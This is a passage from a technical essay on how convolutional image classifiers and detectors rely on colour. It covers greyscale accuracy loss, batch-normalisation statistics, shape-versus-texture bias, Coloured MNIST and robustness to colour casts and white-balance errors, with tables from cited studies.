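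Re-estimation tests the explanation best when there is a control. The tester re-estimates the statistics once on grey images and once on the colour versions of the same images, each time measuring accuracy on a separate test set in the matching version. If greyscale accuracy rises by 4 points and colour accuracy doesn't change, at least 4 points of the drop were shift loss, because the same filters can now recognise those grey photographs. A failure to improve is much weaker evidence, because the pattern of signals may be unfamiliar in ways that a new mean and spread cannot correct.

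A gain would not show that batch normalisation caused the loss, either. In an undated post, *adapt bn*, Keller Jordan applied an equivalent correction to networks without batch normalisation. He measured each unit's mean and spread on the training images, then shifted and rescaled its output on the test images to match. Networks that started from similar accuracy on corrupted images gained about the same amount with or without batch normalisation, and the largest models gained nothing. AlexNet, which has no batch normalisation, lost about 23 points in greyscale in the test by Mertens and colleagues. The mismatch therefore starts with the filters, and the stored statistics are one place where it does harm.

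### Detectors trained in greyscale and tested in colour

The reverse failure shows the role of the stored statistics more clearly. *A Kernel-Aware Regularization Model for Chromatic-Robust Detection* (2026), an August preprint that has not been peer reviewed, studies object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it. The researchers started with four versions of YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, that had already been trained on colour photographs. They then trained them further on either the colour or the greyscale version of a standard photograph collection.

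The table shows the mAP50 scores of the greyscale-trained detectors. The maximum score is 1, and a predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. The last column is for detectors trained with a penalty that limits the number of colour-opponent filters.

| Detector | Tested in greyscale | Tested in colour | Tested in colour, with penalty |
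|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26s | 0.845 | 0.592 | 0.833 |
| YOLO11s | 0.833 | 0.722 | 0.834 |
| YOLOv8s | 0.827 | 0.692 | 0.771 |
| YOLOv5su | 0.810 | 0.751 | 0.810 |

Without the penalty, these detectors lost 6 to 25 points in colour, a wider range than the 10 to 20% in the preprint's abstract. The colour-trained detectors lost only 2.5 to 3.3 points in greyscale.

The proposed cause is that the spread batch normalisation stores for the opponent filters gradually shrinks during greyscale training, because those filters produce almost no output. When colour returns, the filters respond at full strength and the network divides their output by this tiny spread. If the stored spread of the red-minus-green filter had shrunk from 0.8 to 0.024, the berry pixel would come out at about 120 instead of 3.6.

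Two findings support this account. The channels whose spread had collapsed were mostly those with opponent filters. And when the researchers used the penalty to encourage opponent filters instead of discouraging them, the colour score of YOLO26s fell further, to 0.428. But the penalty changes the weights as well as the statistics. The preprint does not include the more direct test of re-estimating the greyscale-trained detectors' statistics on colour images while changing nothing else.

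The result seems to conflict with that of Vogelsang and colleagues, whose AlexNets trained only on greyscale images and still coped well with colour. The difference is probably because the AlexNets lacked batch normalisation and started from random weights, while the detectors started with opponent filters from colour training, which greyscale training does little to remove. A colour model adapted to grey images may therefore no longer work in colour.

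### Colour in the deeper layers

In *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk (2017) compared how units in every layer of VGG-19 responded to thousands of photographs in colour and greyscale. They averaged each unit's output over the picture and over all photographs, then subtracted the greyscale average from the colour one. They counted a unit as colour-sensitive if this difference, in either direction, exceeded two standard deviations of the differences in its layer.

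By this rule, about 7.1% of the units in each layer were colour-sensitive. The share varied little between layers largely because the rule adjusts to each one. In a bell curve centred on zero, for example, about 4.6% of values lie more than two standard deviations from zero, however wide the curve is. The average sensitivity is more informative. It fell with depth, while units became more specific to particular classes. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) applied a different index to a related network and classed 40% of the units in the first layer as colour-selective, 30% in the second and about 20% in deeper layers. The percentages depend on the definition, but in both analyses colour became less prominent with depth without disappearing.

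Colour also becomes harder to separate from other features in deeper layers. Rafegas and Vanrell (2017), in *Color Representation in CNNs*, describe opponent signals in the early layers and colour strongly entangled with shape in the deeper ones. One unit in a late layer of VGG-19 responded mainly to yellow buses. Engilberge and colleagues also tested the colour-sensitive units on images of a single colour. Some units did not respond to any of these images, presumably because they needed a shape or texture as well.

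Kihara and colleagues examined the early layers of their ResNet-34 by rotating the hue of the input in steps of 30 degrees. Many channels already changed substantially in the first layer. They compared this network with one trained to reproduce the outputs of a model trained on recordings from event cameras, which register only changes in brightness. Very few of the second network's early channels changed with hue. Removing colour lowered its accuracy by only 0.9 points, compared with 11.5 for the ordinary network, but its accuracy on colour images was just 53.5%.

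These feature maps are suggestive, but Kihara and colleagues marked the changing channels without giving a threshold or a count. Rotating the hue in HSV also changes brightness, so even the output of a filter that ignores colour can change.

Their measurements show that looking only at the first-layer weights can be misleading. The average correlation between a filter's red, green and blue weights was 0.549 in the ordinary network and 0.544 in another network, which had learned from both the event model and the usual labels. By this measure, the two first layers use colour about equally. Yet the second network lost 5.1 points in greyscale, less than half as much as the ordinary network. The researchers concluded that most of the change was in the group of layers just after the first, based on small differences in filter similarity between single training runs.

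### Checking a new model

A tester can begin with the weights, which requires no images. The detector preprint scores each first-layer filter by splitting its squared weights into a brightness part and a colour part. At each position in the filter, the brightness part is the square of the summed weights divided by three, and the colour part is the rest. Adding up each part over all positions gives

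colour score = colour part / (brightness part + colour part).

Equal weights score 0, and the weights 1, −1 and 0 score 1. The preprint treats filters that score above 0.9 as colour filters. Moderate scores are ambiguous because the BT.601 luma weights score 0.25, so it also helps to compare filters directly with the greyscale formula. Bhatta and colleagues did this for face matchers and found that some filters matched the formula closely while others pointed in quite different directions. The size of the weights also matters, because a filter with weights close to zero can have a high score and no influence.

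The ranking identifies, by arithmetic alone, which filters will barely respond to grey images. It doesn't show that the network relies on them, and it can miss colour that passes through other filters. For example, two filters with red, green and blue weights of 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, 1, 0.8 both score about 0.01, but a second-layer filter that subtracts one output from the other has effective weights of 0.2, −0.2, 0, a pure red-minus-green signal. This may be why the penalty on opponent filters made so little difference to the colour-trained detectors. Their scores changed by at most 0.4 points in colour or greyscale, so they still lost a similar amount when colour was removed.

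The next step is to run pairs of colour and grey images through the model and compare the outputs of each layer. Engilberge and colleagues' measure can miss a unit that rises on half of the images and falls on the other half, because the changes cancel. Averaging the absolute changes across pairs, then dividing by the unit's normal spread on colour images, avoids this. The comparison shows how far through the network the effect of removing colour reaches and which units change most. It doesn't show where the network computes colour, since a late unit may only be passing on a change from the first layer, and a large change may have no effect on the model's answer.

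Testing whether the network relies on its colour-sensitive units requires an intervention, such as fixing the outputs of the most colour-sensitive units at a constant and measuring accuracy on colour images again. Each unit's average output is a better constant than zero, which may be an unusual input for the next layer. The control is to disable the same number of randomly chosen units in the same way. If the colour-sensitive units matter, accuracy on colour images should fall more than in the control, especially for classes with a typical colour, such as lemons. Accuracy on greyscale images should hardly change if the units were already almost constant on those images.

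The results need checking class by class, because average accuracy can hide large losses in a few classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes a network that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place. Disabling a unit that responded to beds lowered its overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but badly damaged recognition of the classes that involve beds. The average can even be misleading about whether a type of unit is useful. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues, 2020) reports that deleting a highly selective unit slightly improved performance, although networks with both selective and non-selective units did better than networks with only one type.

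If disabling the units lowers accuracy on colour images, the trained network depends on them. If accuracy doesn't fall, other units may carry the same information, so the tester should disable larger groups before concluding that colour doesn't matter. A more specific test gives the model a colour photograph but sets the selected units to the outputs they would have for the greyscale version. If this reproduces most of the greyscale errors, removing colour causes those errors through its effect on these units.

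## What the loss says about the features a model has learned

The drop in accuracy when colour is removed measures a model's reliance on colour. It does not measure preference, which is the cue the model follows when two cues disagree. A model can strongly prefer colour but lose little accuracy without it, and a model that relies on colour may still follow another cue when the two disagree.

Suppose a model's class scores add up evidence from separate cues. In a photograph of a lemon, the outline and pitted skin add 3 points to the lemon score, the yellow adds 2, and no other class gets more than 1. In greyscale, lemon still wins by 3 to 1, so this photograph adds nothing to the accuracy drop. If someone dyes the lemon blue, the colour might add 4 points to the blueberry score, and blueberry would win by 4 to 3. A greyscale test would not reveal this preference for colour over shape. Another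 model might use yellow only to separate lemons from limes. It would lose accuracy in greyscale but still classify a lemon-yellow chair as a chair.

### The dispute over texture and shape

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known test of whether classifiers favour shape or texture. It used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface of another, to make images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and four ImageNet networks sorted 1,280 of these images into 16 everyday categories. A substantial share of the answers matched neither the shape nor the texture. Among the rest, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50's matched the texture 77.9% of the time and the other three networks' matched it 57% to 83% of the time.

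The same study includes a small greyscale test, in which networks recognised objects as well in grey as in colour. Geirhos and colleagues used only photographs that all four networks had classified correctly in colour, and every object stood on a white background. Because these pictures were easy, the result is weak evidence about ordinary photographs. AlexNet, one of the four networks, lost accuracy on randomly chosen greyscale photographs in the 2017 test.

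Burgert and colleagues object that the conflict images don't isolate texture, because style transfer also copies colour and pieces of outline. A tabby cat repainted as an elephant takes on the elephant's grey as well as its wrinkles, so some answers counted as texture may be based on colour. Converting the conflict images to greyscale and counting again would show roughly how many. They also point out that the texture covers the background, which gives it more area than the shape, and that people answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

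Burgert and colleagues measured how much networks rely on each cue by suppressing one cue at a time. A plainly trained ResNet-50 kept 0.80 of its accuracy when a smoothing filter weakened the texture. It kept 0.83 when they cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, but 0.28 with a 6 by 6 grid. Greyscale reduced accuracy less than any of these changes. They conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of parts such as an ear or a wheel. With the 6 by 6 grid, modern training raised the figure to 0.62, and people kept 0.76.

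They also suppressed two cues at once in pretrained networks. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower when only texture remained, and almost entirely lost when only colour remained. This suggests that, in everyday photographs, colour supplements shape and texture but is seldom enough to identify an object by itself.

Shuffling also adds hard edges between the pieces. As a control, Burgert and colleagues drew the edges of a shuffled 8 by 8 grid onto intact pictures. The plain ResNet-50 scored 0.54 on these and 0.07 on the fully shuffled versions. The lines interrupt some contours, but they probably do much of their damage because they are unfamiliar. Any suppression test can mix the effects of missing information and unfamiliar input, as greyscale does.

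A further difficulty is that two operations may destroy different amounts of useful information. A network could lose more accuracy from shuffling than from smoothing simply because shuffling does more damage to the picture. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the operations on one scale. They described 800 photographs from the 16 categories with hand-designed measurements of detail in each colour channel, and calculated how well these separate the categories:

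separability = scatter between categories / scatter within categories

degradation index = 1 − separability of altered images / separability of originals.

An operation that lowers the separability from 2 to 1.5 has an index of 0.25. Jiang and colleagues varied the strength of a Gaussian blur, which weakens texture, and of a grid distortion, which disrupts shape by bending the picture. When the two operations had the same index, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from the blur. By this test, they rely more on texture than on shape.

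The choice of operations partly explains the reversal. Gaussian blur weakens outlines as well as texture, whereas the filter in the earlier experiment preserves edges better. Grid distortion avoids the hard cuts that shuffling makes. The table gives the retained accuracy at one fixed strength of each operation, before any matching. Four of the five convolutional networks already lost more from blur than from distortion.

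| Network | Blur | Distortion | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| EfficientNet | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Average of five vision transformers | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.96 |

Jiang and colleagues fitted the index to the same 800 photographs that they then altered, using up to 512 dimensions. With so many dimensions for so few photographs, the originals probably look better separated than new photographs would, and almost any change to them could raise the index. Three other measures of separation gave broadly similar trends. It is therefore still unclear whether the models rely more on texture or shape, and the answer may depend on how a tester defines and removes each.

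Greyscale caused the smallest loss for all ten networks in this study, as it did for the plain ResNet-50 in the earlier one. But Jiang and colleagues tested greyscale only as one fixed condition and never placed it on their index. Ranking colour last therefore has the same flaw they found in the comparison of texture and shape, because greyscale may simply remove less class information than a strong blur. The index is sensitive to colour, so a tester could calculate its value for greyscale images and compare them with images blurred to the same value. Without that comparison, it is safe to conclude only that removing all the colour causes a smaller loss in these networks than a moderately strong blur does.

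A network can also contain information that seldom decides its answers. *Shape or Texture* (2021) estimates that, in a standard ResNet-50, 14% of the last layer before the class scores encodes shape and 40% encodes texture. Training on the repainted photographs of Stylized ImageNet changes these shares to 26% and 23%. Although the shares are then nearly equal, the network classifies by shape in 81% of the conflicts between the two cues, up from 22%. The hue-rotation test by Mertens and colleagues showed that this stronger preference for shape did not make the network less sensitive to colour.

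### Why training favours colour

Training rewards any cue that predicts the labels, including one that will fail later. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) demonstrates this with Coloured MNIST, an artificial task based on handwritten digits. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, but the researchers flip a random 25% of the labels. They then colour each digit red or green so that the colour matches the label in 80% of one group of training images, 90% of the other, and only 10% of the test images.

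The digit predicts the label 75% of the time in both training and the test, while colour predicts it 85% of the time on average in training and 10% of the time in the test. The table gives the accuracy of three models and of the best possible model that ignores colour.

| Model | Training images (%) | Test images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8 | 66.9 |
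| Greyscale-trained | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible without colour | 75 | 75 |

The standard model comes close to following colour alone, which would score 85% and 10%. Its extra 2.4 points in training must come from memorising some of the images or from chance, because no rule that combines digit and colour can beat 85% on new images of this kind. Invariant risk minimisation, the method the paper proposes, penalises features whose relation to the label differs between the training groups, as colour's does.

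The greyscale-trained model cannot use colour, so comparing the standard model with it shows how much colour helps or hurts in each setting. Colour adds 13.9 points on the training images and subtracts 55.9 points on the test images. This is an extreme case of the negative information loss that misleading colours can cause. Someone who tested the models only on the training images would conclude that colour is a useful cue.

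*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports a later experiment on another coloured version of the digits, in which invariant risk minimisation did no better than standard training, while the greyscale baseline worked perfectly. But greyscale is the right reference only if colour is the unreliable cue. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) also includes the opposite case, in which colour keeps its relation to the label and the digit does not, so a greyscale model has only the misleading cue.

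Colour was the more predictive cue in Coloured MNIST's training images, so networks' reliance on it there does not show that they have a built-in bias towards colour. To separate bias from predictiveness, Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used images that each combine one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They trained a linear classifier to identify each property from a network's upper layers. Even when the network was untrained, the classifier identified colour most accurately, followed by shape and then texture. It identified colour perfectly from the last filter layer of an untrained AlexNet.

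Each colour was then paired with one shape, so that either property was enough to predict the label. After training, colour could be read almost perfectly from AlexNet, but shape was much less readable, and in some layers less readable than before training. The network had lost information about shape even though shape predicted the label perfectly, evidently because colour did too and was easier to learn. When shape and texture both predicted the label, shape was more readable. This reverses their order in the conflict images, so a ranking of cues from artificial pictures may not carry over to photographs.

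Training does not always favour colour, however. When shape predicted the label perfectly and colour predicted it only partly, training made shape more readable and generally left colour unchanged or made it less readable, except when colour was very highly correlated with the label. Hermann and Lampinen also found that training could favour an easy cue that was right 80% of the time over a harder one that was right 90% of the time. The inputs in that test were lists of 32 ones and zeros, so the result is only indirect evidence that training on photographs would favour colour over a more reliable shape cue.

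Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, likewise made several cues equally predictive and found that networks favoured simple ones, including colour. Their explanation is that far more settings of a network's weights solve the task through a simple cue than through a complicated one, so training is more likely to arrive at a solution that uses a simple cue. A cue is simple in this sense if it has a short description. A weighted sum at a single pixel can separate red from blue, while an outline depends on the arrangement of many pixels.

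### Wrong colour and missing colour

If a model uses colour as evidence, wrong colours should reduce its accuracy more than missing colours. Turning a lemon grey removes the evidence its yellow provides, and turning it blue also adds evidence for some other class. Singh and colleagues tested this with the channel swap that turns red objects blue. The table shows the accuracy of their ResNet-18 networks, which they trained from scratch on normal colours.

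| Dataset | Greyscale (%) | Swapped colours (%) | Further loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 64.13 | 52.47 | 11.66 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 47.75 | 31.77 | 15.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | 29.90 | 22.86 | 7.04 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 19.40 | 15.47 | 3.93 |
| CUB-200 birds | 12.40 | 6.03 | 6.37 |
| Oxford Flowers | 16.88 | 9.68 | 7.20 |

Models did worse with swapped colours than with greyscale on all six datasets. People showed the same order in Tanaka and Presnell's key-press experiment, where they were slowest to recognise objects in the wrong colour. The flower result is less certain than it looks, because the greyscale score varied by almost 5 points between training runs. The pet result is much firmer, because the gap was 16 points and the variation was less than one point.

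Singh and colleagues mention a second possible explanation, that swapped images might reduce accuracy more than greyscale ones because they are less familiar to the model. The swap changes the distribution of pixel values more than greyscale does. For flowers, the divergence from the originals is 0.13 for swapped images and 0.09 for greyscale ones. Divergence predicts lost accuracy only weakly, but this difference still leaves the cause uncertain. The swap's effect on brightness could also contribute.

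The wrong answers would be better evidence. If the network mistakes red flowers that have been turned blue mainly for blue species, it is using the new colour to identify them, but if the errors spread over species of every colour, the unfamiliar input is the more likely cause. The tester should compare these errors with those on the grey versions, because the network may often choose some species wrongly whatever the colour.

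Training on altered colours can make a network more accurate on wrongly coloured images than on grey ones. Singh and colleagues trained another flower network on images with randomly swapped colour channels, then finished its training on natural colours. It scored 96.17% on swapped images and 85.44% on grey ones. Greyscale is therefore not always a neutral midpoint between right and wrong colour, because its effect depends on the images used in training.

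Burgert and colleagues compared converting images to greyscale with randomly shuffling their colour channels, and found similar effects on most of their datasets. The exception was skin lesions, where shuffling caused a larger loss. Unless the software prevents it, a random shuffle leaves the three channels in their original order one time in six, which would make wrong colours seem less harmful than they are.

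### Medical and satellite images

Tests on everyday photographs may underestimate how much colour matters in other kinds of image. In a second experiment, Burgert and colleagues trained the same network design, ResNet-50, on five medical and five satellite image collections and suppressed each cue in turn. The medical collections cover stained tissue, blood cells, skin lesions, retinas and chest X-rays.

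Greyscale substantially lowered accuracy on most of the medical collections, but not on the chest X-rays, which have no colour to remove. Shape mattered less for the medical images than for everyday photographs, and the effect of removing texture ranged from moderate for tissue and blood cells to small for retinas and skin lesions. On the satellite images, removing texture greatly reduced accuracy, probably because fields and residential areas differ more in pattern than in outline. Greyscale also reduced accuracy notably on these images, which Burgert and colleagues attribute to strong links between colour and types of land cover.

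These networks started from random weights, which tends to increase dependence on colour. Starting from ImageNet weights left the overall pattern much the same, although it reduced the loss from removing texture or colour by up to 20% on satellite images. The larger losses therefore seem to come mainly from the images and labels.

Burgert and colleagues interpret the medical result as a sign that colour is very important for diagnosis. That is plausible for skin and stained tissue, but the experiment does not establish it, because they did not train a second set of networks on greyscale images. A greyscale-trained network might classify blood cells almost as well by the shape of the nucleus. If so, most of the loss would be shift loss, and the colour-trained network would be relying on colour when it could have learned to use shape instead.

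### When reliance is a fault

A model can reasonably rely on colour when colour helps to define the label. People who grade tomatoes for ripeness look at their colour, so a model that ignored it would be a worse grader, and a large loss in greyscale is to be expected. Reliance on colour is more suspect when colour merely accompanies the label. *Invariant Risk Minimization* gives the example of a model that detects cows by the large green areas around them and so would fail to detect a cow on a beach.

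The same paper argues that causal relations tend to hold across environments, while non-causal associations may change. Taken strictly, this would rule out useful features such as the yellow of a lemon, which is a fairly dependable effect of the kind of fruit it is, but not a cause. For a classifier, it is more practical to ask whether the process linking colour to class will still operate where the model is used.

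The source of the labels affects what the loss shows about the learned features. *Invariant Risk Minimization* suggests that the relation between pixels and labels is often stable when people label photographs by looking at them, because annotators elsewhere would judge the same picture in the same way. If the label comes from outside the image, such as a biopsy result attached to an X-ray, the relation can change from place to place. In stained tissue, for example, a laboratory's dyes may give its slides a particular tint. If that laboratory supplies most of the cancer cases, the tint will predict cancer in the training data but not elsewhere.

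A tester can look for unstable colour cues before deploying a model. One way is to group the training images by camera, site or season, fit a simple classifier to their average colours alone, and compare its accuracy across the groups. In Coloured MNIST, colour would predict the label with 80% accuracy in one group and 90% in the other, while the digit would predict it with 75% accuracy in both, so the comparison would show that colour is unstable. Similar accuracy in every group is only weak evidence that colour is a stable cue, because all the groups may share a coincidence that is absent where the model is used. For example, if every photograph of a cow comes from a farm with green pasture, no grouping will show that green is an unreliable cue for cows.

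How much instability a user can accept depends on how often the cue will fail. On new images like those in training, the standard Coloured MNIST model can score at most 85%, compared with about 73.5% for the greyscale-trained one. On images with the reversed colours, the scores are 17.1% and 73.0%. If p is the share of reversed images, the two models are equally accurate when

85 − 67.9p = 73.5 − 0.5p,

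which gives p = 0.17. The colour model is better only if fewer than about one image in six has reversed colours. The same calculation works for greyscale input, with p as the share of grey images and the two models' accuracies in colour and in greyscale.

Even a dependable colour cue is a problem if some images will have no colour. For example, a library tagging black-and-white prints doesn't benefit from a model that has learned to associate lemons with yellow. The library's options depend on how much of the drop in accuracy is shift loss. Where colour carries information that shape and texture lack, a model that stopped using it would also lose accuracy on colour photographs.

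## Whether greyscale robustness carries over to other image changes

A network that does well in greyscale can still fail when its input is tinted, noisy or reduced to outlines. The clearest evidence comes from Kihara and colleagues, who in September 2026 trained several ResNet-34 networks on ImageNet by different methods and ran the same tests on all of them.

### One design, four kinds of training

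The baseline network trained for 120 passes through ImageNet's training photographs. Each pass varied them with random crops, mirroring, erased patches and RandAugment, a standard set of distortions that includes changes in colour and contrast. The noise-trained network had the same number of passes and the same distortions, but about half of its images also carried speckle with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 levels out of 255. The stylised network trained on equal shares of ordinary photographs and repainted ones from Stylized ImageNet.

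Adversarial training alters each training image so that the network is likely to misclassify it. For every channel of every pixel, an algorithm calculates whether raising or lowering the value would increase the network's error, then moves the value 2 levels in that direction. Kihara and colleagues repeated this step ten times per image but kept every value within 8 levels of the original, so the picture looks almost the same to a person. They trained their adversarial network only on these altered images.

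| Network | Colour (%) | Greyscale (%) | Hue rotation (%) | Fine noise (%) | Pixel-attack score | Shape preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 73.90 | 62.45 | 61.8 | 44.3 | 6.2 | 0.212 |
| Adversarial | 66.02 | 49.50 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 24.1 | 0.572 |
| Noise-trained | 74.35 | 63.32 | 62.6 | 58.2 | 11.5 | 0.258 |
| Stylised | 72.18 | 62.53 | 62.3 | 61.8 | 6.5 | 0.428 |

The hue-rotation figure is the average accuracy over ten angles, 36 degrees apart. Fine noise is speckle nearly as fine as the pixels can show. The pixel-attack score is the area under the curve of accuracy against the size of worst-case pixel changes, for changes of up to 1 level per channel. Shape preference is the share of images whose shape and texture conflict that the network classifies by shape.

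All three alternatives to the baseline raised accuracy under fine noise by 14 to 20 points. In greyscale, noise training added 0.9 points, stylised training added 0.1 and adversarial training lowered accuracy by 13. The adversarially trained network was the most resistant to noise but the worst of the four on greyscale photographs. It also resisted worst-case pixel changes best. Its score of 24.1 on that test apparently corresponds to an average accuracy of about 61% over the range tested, compared with 16% for the baseline.

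Kihara and colleagues trained each network only once, so the differences of less than a point may be due to chance. The 13-point difference is almost certainly too large for that. It was already about 8 points on colour images, and the other 5 come from a larger drop in accuracy (16.5 points instead of 11.5).

Greyscale accuracy predicted average accuracy under hue rotation. The two scores differ by at most 1.1 percentage points in each of the seven networks with published figures for both, including two whose teacher model was trained on event-camera recordings. However, the average covers ten angles, one of which is zero and leaves the image unchanged. Without that angle, the averages are 60.5% for the baseline, 48.9% for the adversarial network, 61.3% for the noise-trained one and 61.2% for the stylised one, all slightly below the greyscale scores. Accuracy also falls sharply at certain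 angles, which the average doesn't show.

Greyscale accuracy poorly predicted how well the networks handled outlines. The baseline and the stylised network tied in greyscale, but the baseline scored 41.4% on pictures reduced to pure black and white and 10.8% on edge drawings, while the stylised network scored 51.6% and 25.8%. The adversarial network scored only 4.4% on edge drawings, although it had the strongest shape preference of the four. A network can evidently prefer shape to texture when the two conflict and still be poor at recognising objects from their outlines. The stylised network's preference score may overstate its preference for shape, because the same repainting method produced the conflict images and half of its training images.

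### Why resisting small changes might increase reliance on colour

Kihara and colleagues offer two unconfirmed explanations for the adversarial network's weakness. First, its training covers small changes to individual pixels, whereas hue rotation changes the whole picture in a coordinated way. Second, if the training discourages the use of fine texture, the network may rely more on the remaining cues, including colour.

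The sizes of the changes make this plausible. A limit of 8 levels allows the red berry pixel (200, 30, 30) to fade only to (192, 38, 38). Greyscale conversion turns it into (81, 81, 81), lowering its red value by 119 levels. The 8-level limit is still large enough to erase a faint texture whose light and dark lines differ by 5 levels. Adversarial training therefore makes faint texture unreliable but leaves large areas of colour almost intact.

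Random noise also leaves the colours intact. Averaging over the 49 positions of a first-layer filter reduces noise of 25 levels to about 3.6, so a red patch still produces a strong red signal. The result for the network trained on stylised images is more surprising, because half of its training images had colours taken from paintings. But colour was still a useful cue in the ordinary half, and the network may have learned to use it there.

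The comparison cannot confirm the explanation, because the adversarial network was also trained for only 50 passes through the data, without the erased patches or RandAugment. RandAugment's colour changes may have made the other networks less sensitive to colour. Training a network on unaltered photographs with the same reduced recipe would show how much of the loss comes from the recipe.

Changing the training recipe can improve accuracy on rotated images. Kihara and colleagues retrained the baseline for 300 passes with extra techniques, such as blending pairs of images. Its average accuracy across the nine rotation angles rose from 60.5% to 64.0%, a larger gain than noise or stylised training produced.

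### Colour casts

Tinting a photograph often lowers a classifier's accuracy more than removing its colour does. In *Impact of Colour on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), De and Pedersen applied 15 colour changes to 49,101 colour photographs from the ImageNet validation set. They made the greyscale versions by HSV desaturation, so the scores are not directly comparable with those for luma greyscale. They made the tinted versions by setting one or two of the red, green and blue channels to zero. For example, removing green turns a picture magenta, and removing both red and green turns it blue.

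| Network | Original (%) | HSV greyscale (%) | Magenta cast (%) | Blue cast (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.7 | 32.6 | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| VGG-19 | 72.4 | 57.3 | 25.2 | 9.6 |
| GoogLeNet | 69.8 | 58.9 | 52.5 | 22.6 |
| ResNet | 78.3 | 67.4 | 48.6 | 18.6 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 83.7 | 77.4 | 74.4 | 54.8 |
| EfficientNet-B6 | 84.0 | 77.7 | 71.4 | 36.6 |

The greyscale scores separate the weakest network from the strongest ones, but networks with similar greyscale scores can differ widely under a colour cast. VGG-19 and GoogLeNet are less than 2 points apart in greyscale but 27 points apart under the magenta cast. The two EfficientNets are almost equal in colour and in greyscale, yet B5 is 18 points more accurate under the blue cast.

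The blue cast adds an unfamiliar colour and also destroys information. The red berry pixel (200, 30, 30) and the green leaf pixel (30, 117, 30) both become (0, 0, 30), so the border between them disappears and the picture becomes very dark. The wrong answers suggest that the tint itself also causes errors, of a kind that a greyscale test cannot reveal. De and Pedersen report that the networks classified most of the blue pictures as underwater subjects, such as jellyfish, or as night scenes. When they set every hue to zero, which turns colours reddish, the networks tended to predict classes such as pomegranate, red wine and meat market.

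Small details of the conversion can have large effects. The ResNet scored 72.0% when De and Pedersen set one colour channel of the CIELAB colour system to zero, but 39.4% when they did the same to the red-difference channel of YCbCr, the system that JPEG uses. Zero is the neutral value in CIELAB, but the neutral value in the usual 8-bit form of YCbCr is 128, so setting the channel to zero adds a strong cyan cast, which matches the tinge they describe.

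Their results also qualify the finding on adversarial training. De and Pedersen tested eight sizes of EfficientNet with and without AdvProp, a method that trains on both adversarial and ordinary images and keeps separate batch-normalisation statistics for each. The AdvProp versions were 1.3 to 3.0 points more accurate in greyscale at every size. Training on adversarial images therefore does not always reduce greyscale accuracy, although training on them alone might. Under the blue cast, AdvProp raised accuracy at six sizes and lowered it at two. The accuracy of the largest model, B7, fell from 61.6% to 48.7% under the cast, even though its greyscale accuracy rose from 79.7% to 81.0%.

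De and Pedersen conclude that networks without batch normalisation are more robust to colour changes. Some of that advantage may reflect higher overall accuracy. NF-F0, which does not use batch normalisation, scores 83.2% on the original photographs and 75.9% in greyscale, while EfficientNet-B4, which does, scores 83.0% and 76.1%.

A tint can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy even when all three colour channels remain. Hu and Shi (2022), in *Impact of Color Variation on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, laid 27 flat colours over 50,000 ImageNet photographs at a transparency of 0.4. The black, grey and white overlays serve as a control because they reduce contrast without adding a tint. They lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by between 3 and 6 percentage points from its original 85.8%, while green lowered it to 51.7% and magenta to 49.3%. Most of the loss in accuracy under the green and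 magenta overlays therefore comes from the tint.

The exact figures may be unreliable. A second table gives 72.0% instead of 82.7% for the same ResNet-50 under the black overlay, without explanation. AlexNet scored 71.6% on the original photographs, far above the 56.7% that De and Pedersen measured on validation images, so the photographs probably came from ImageNet's training set. Hu and Shi also conclude that deeper ResNets are no more robust to tints, but in their own results ResNet-152 retained 0.64 of its accuracy under a yellow overlay, while ResNet-18 retained 0.46.

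### Wrong white balance

A camera's white balance scales the colour channels so that white paper looks white under a yellowish lamp or a blue sky. If the camera estimates the light wrongly, the whole picture takes on a colour cast. Afifi and Brown (2019), in *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, found that strong casts of this kind harm both image classification and segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel.

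Unlike greyscale conversion, a tint makes colour-opponent filters respond to surfaces that have no colour of their own. If a wrong setting turns a white wall from (200, 200, 200) into (220, 195, 150), the red-minus-green filter gives 25 across the entire wall before normalisation, instead of zero. A network that works well without the colour signal in greyscale images may still make errors when a tint adds a false one. Converting the tinted wall to luma gives 197 instead of 200, so a test on greyscale copies would barely show the fault.

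Afifi and Brown report that ordinary colour augmentation does not imitate white-balance errors well. This is probably because cameras process colour further after white balance, so multiplying the channels of a finished photograph does not reproduce the error. For a more realistic test, they assembled 15,098 images in the ten CIFAR-10 classes, rendered with real in-camera white-balance settings. Testers without raw camera files could use such a set or an emulator of these errors.

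### Colour changes chosen to mislead

An attacker can search for the colour change most likely to make a network misclassify each photograph. Hosseini and Poovendran showed in 2018 that this works by shifting the colours of whole images until a network's prediction changed, while people could still recognise the object. They called the results "semantic adversarial examples".

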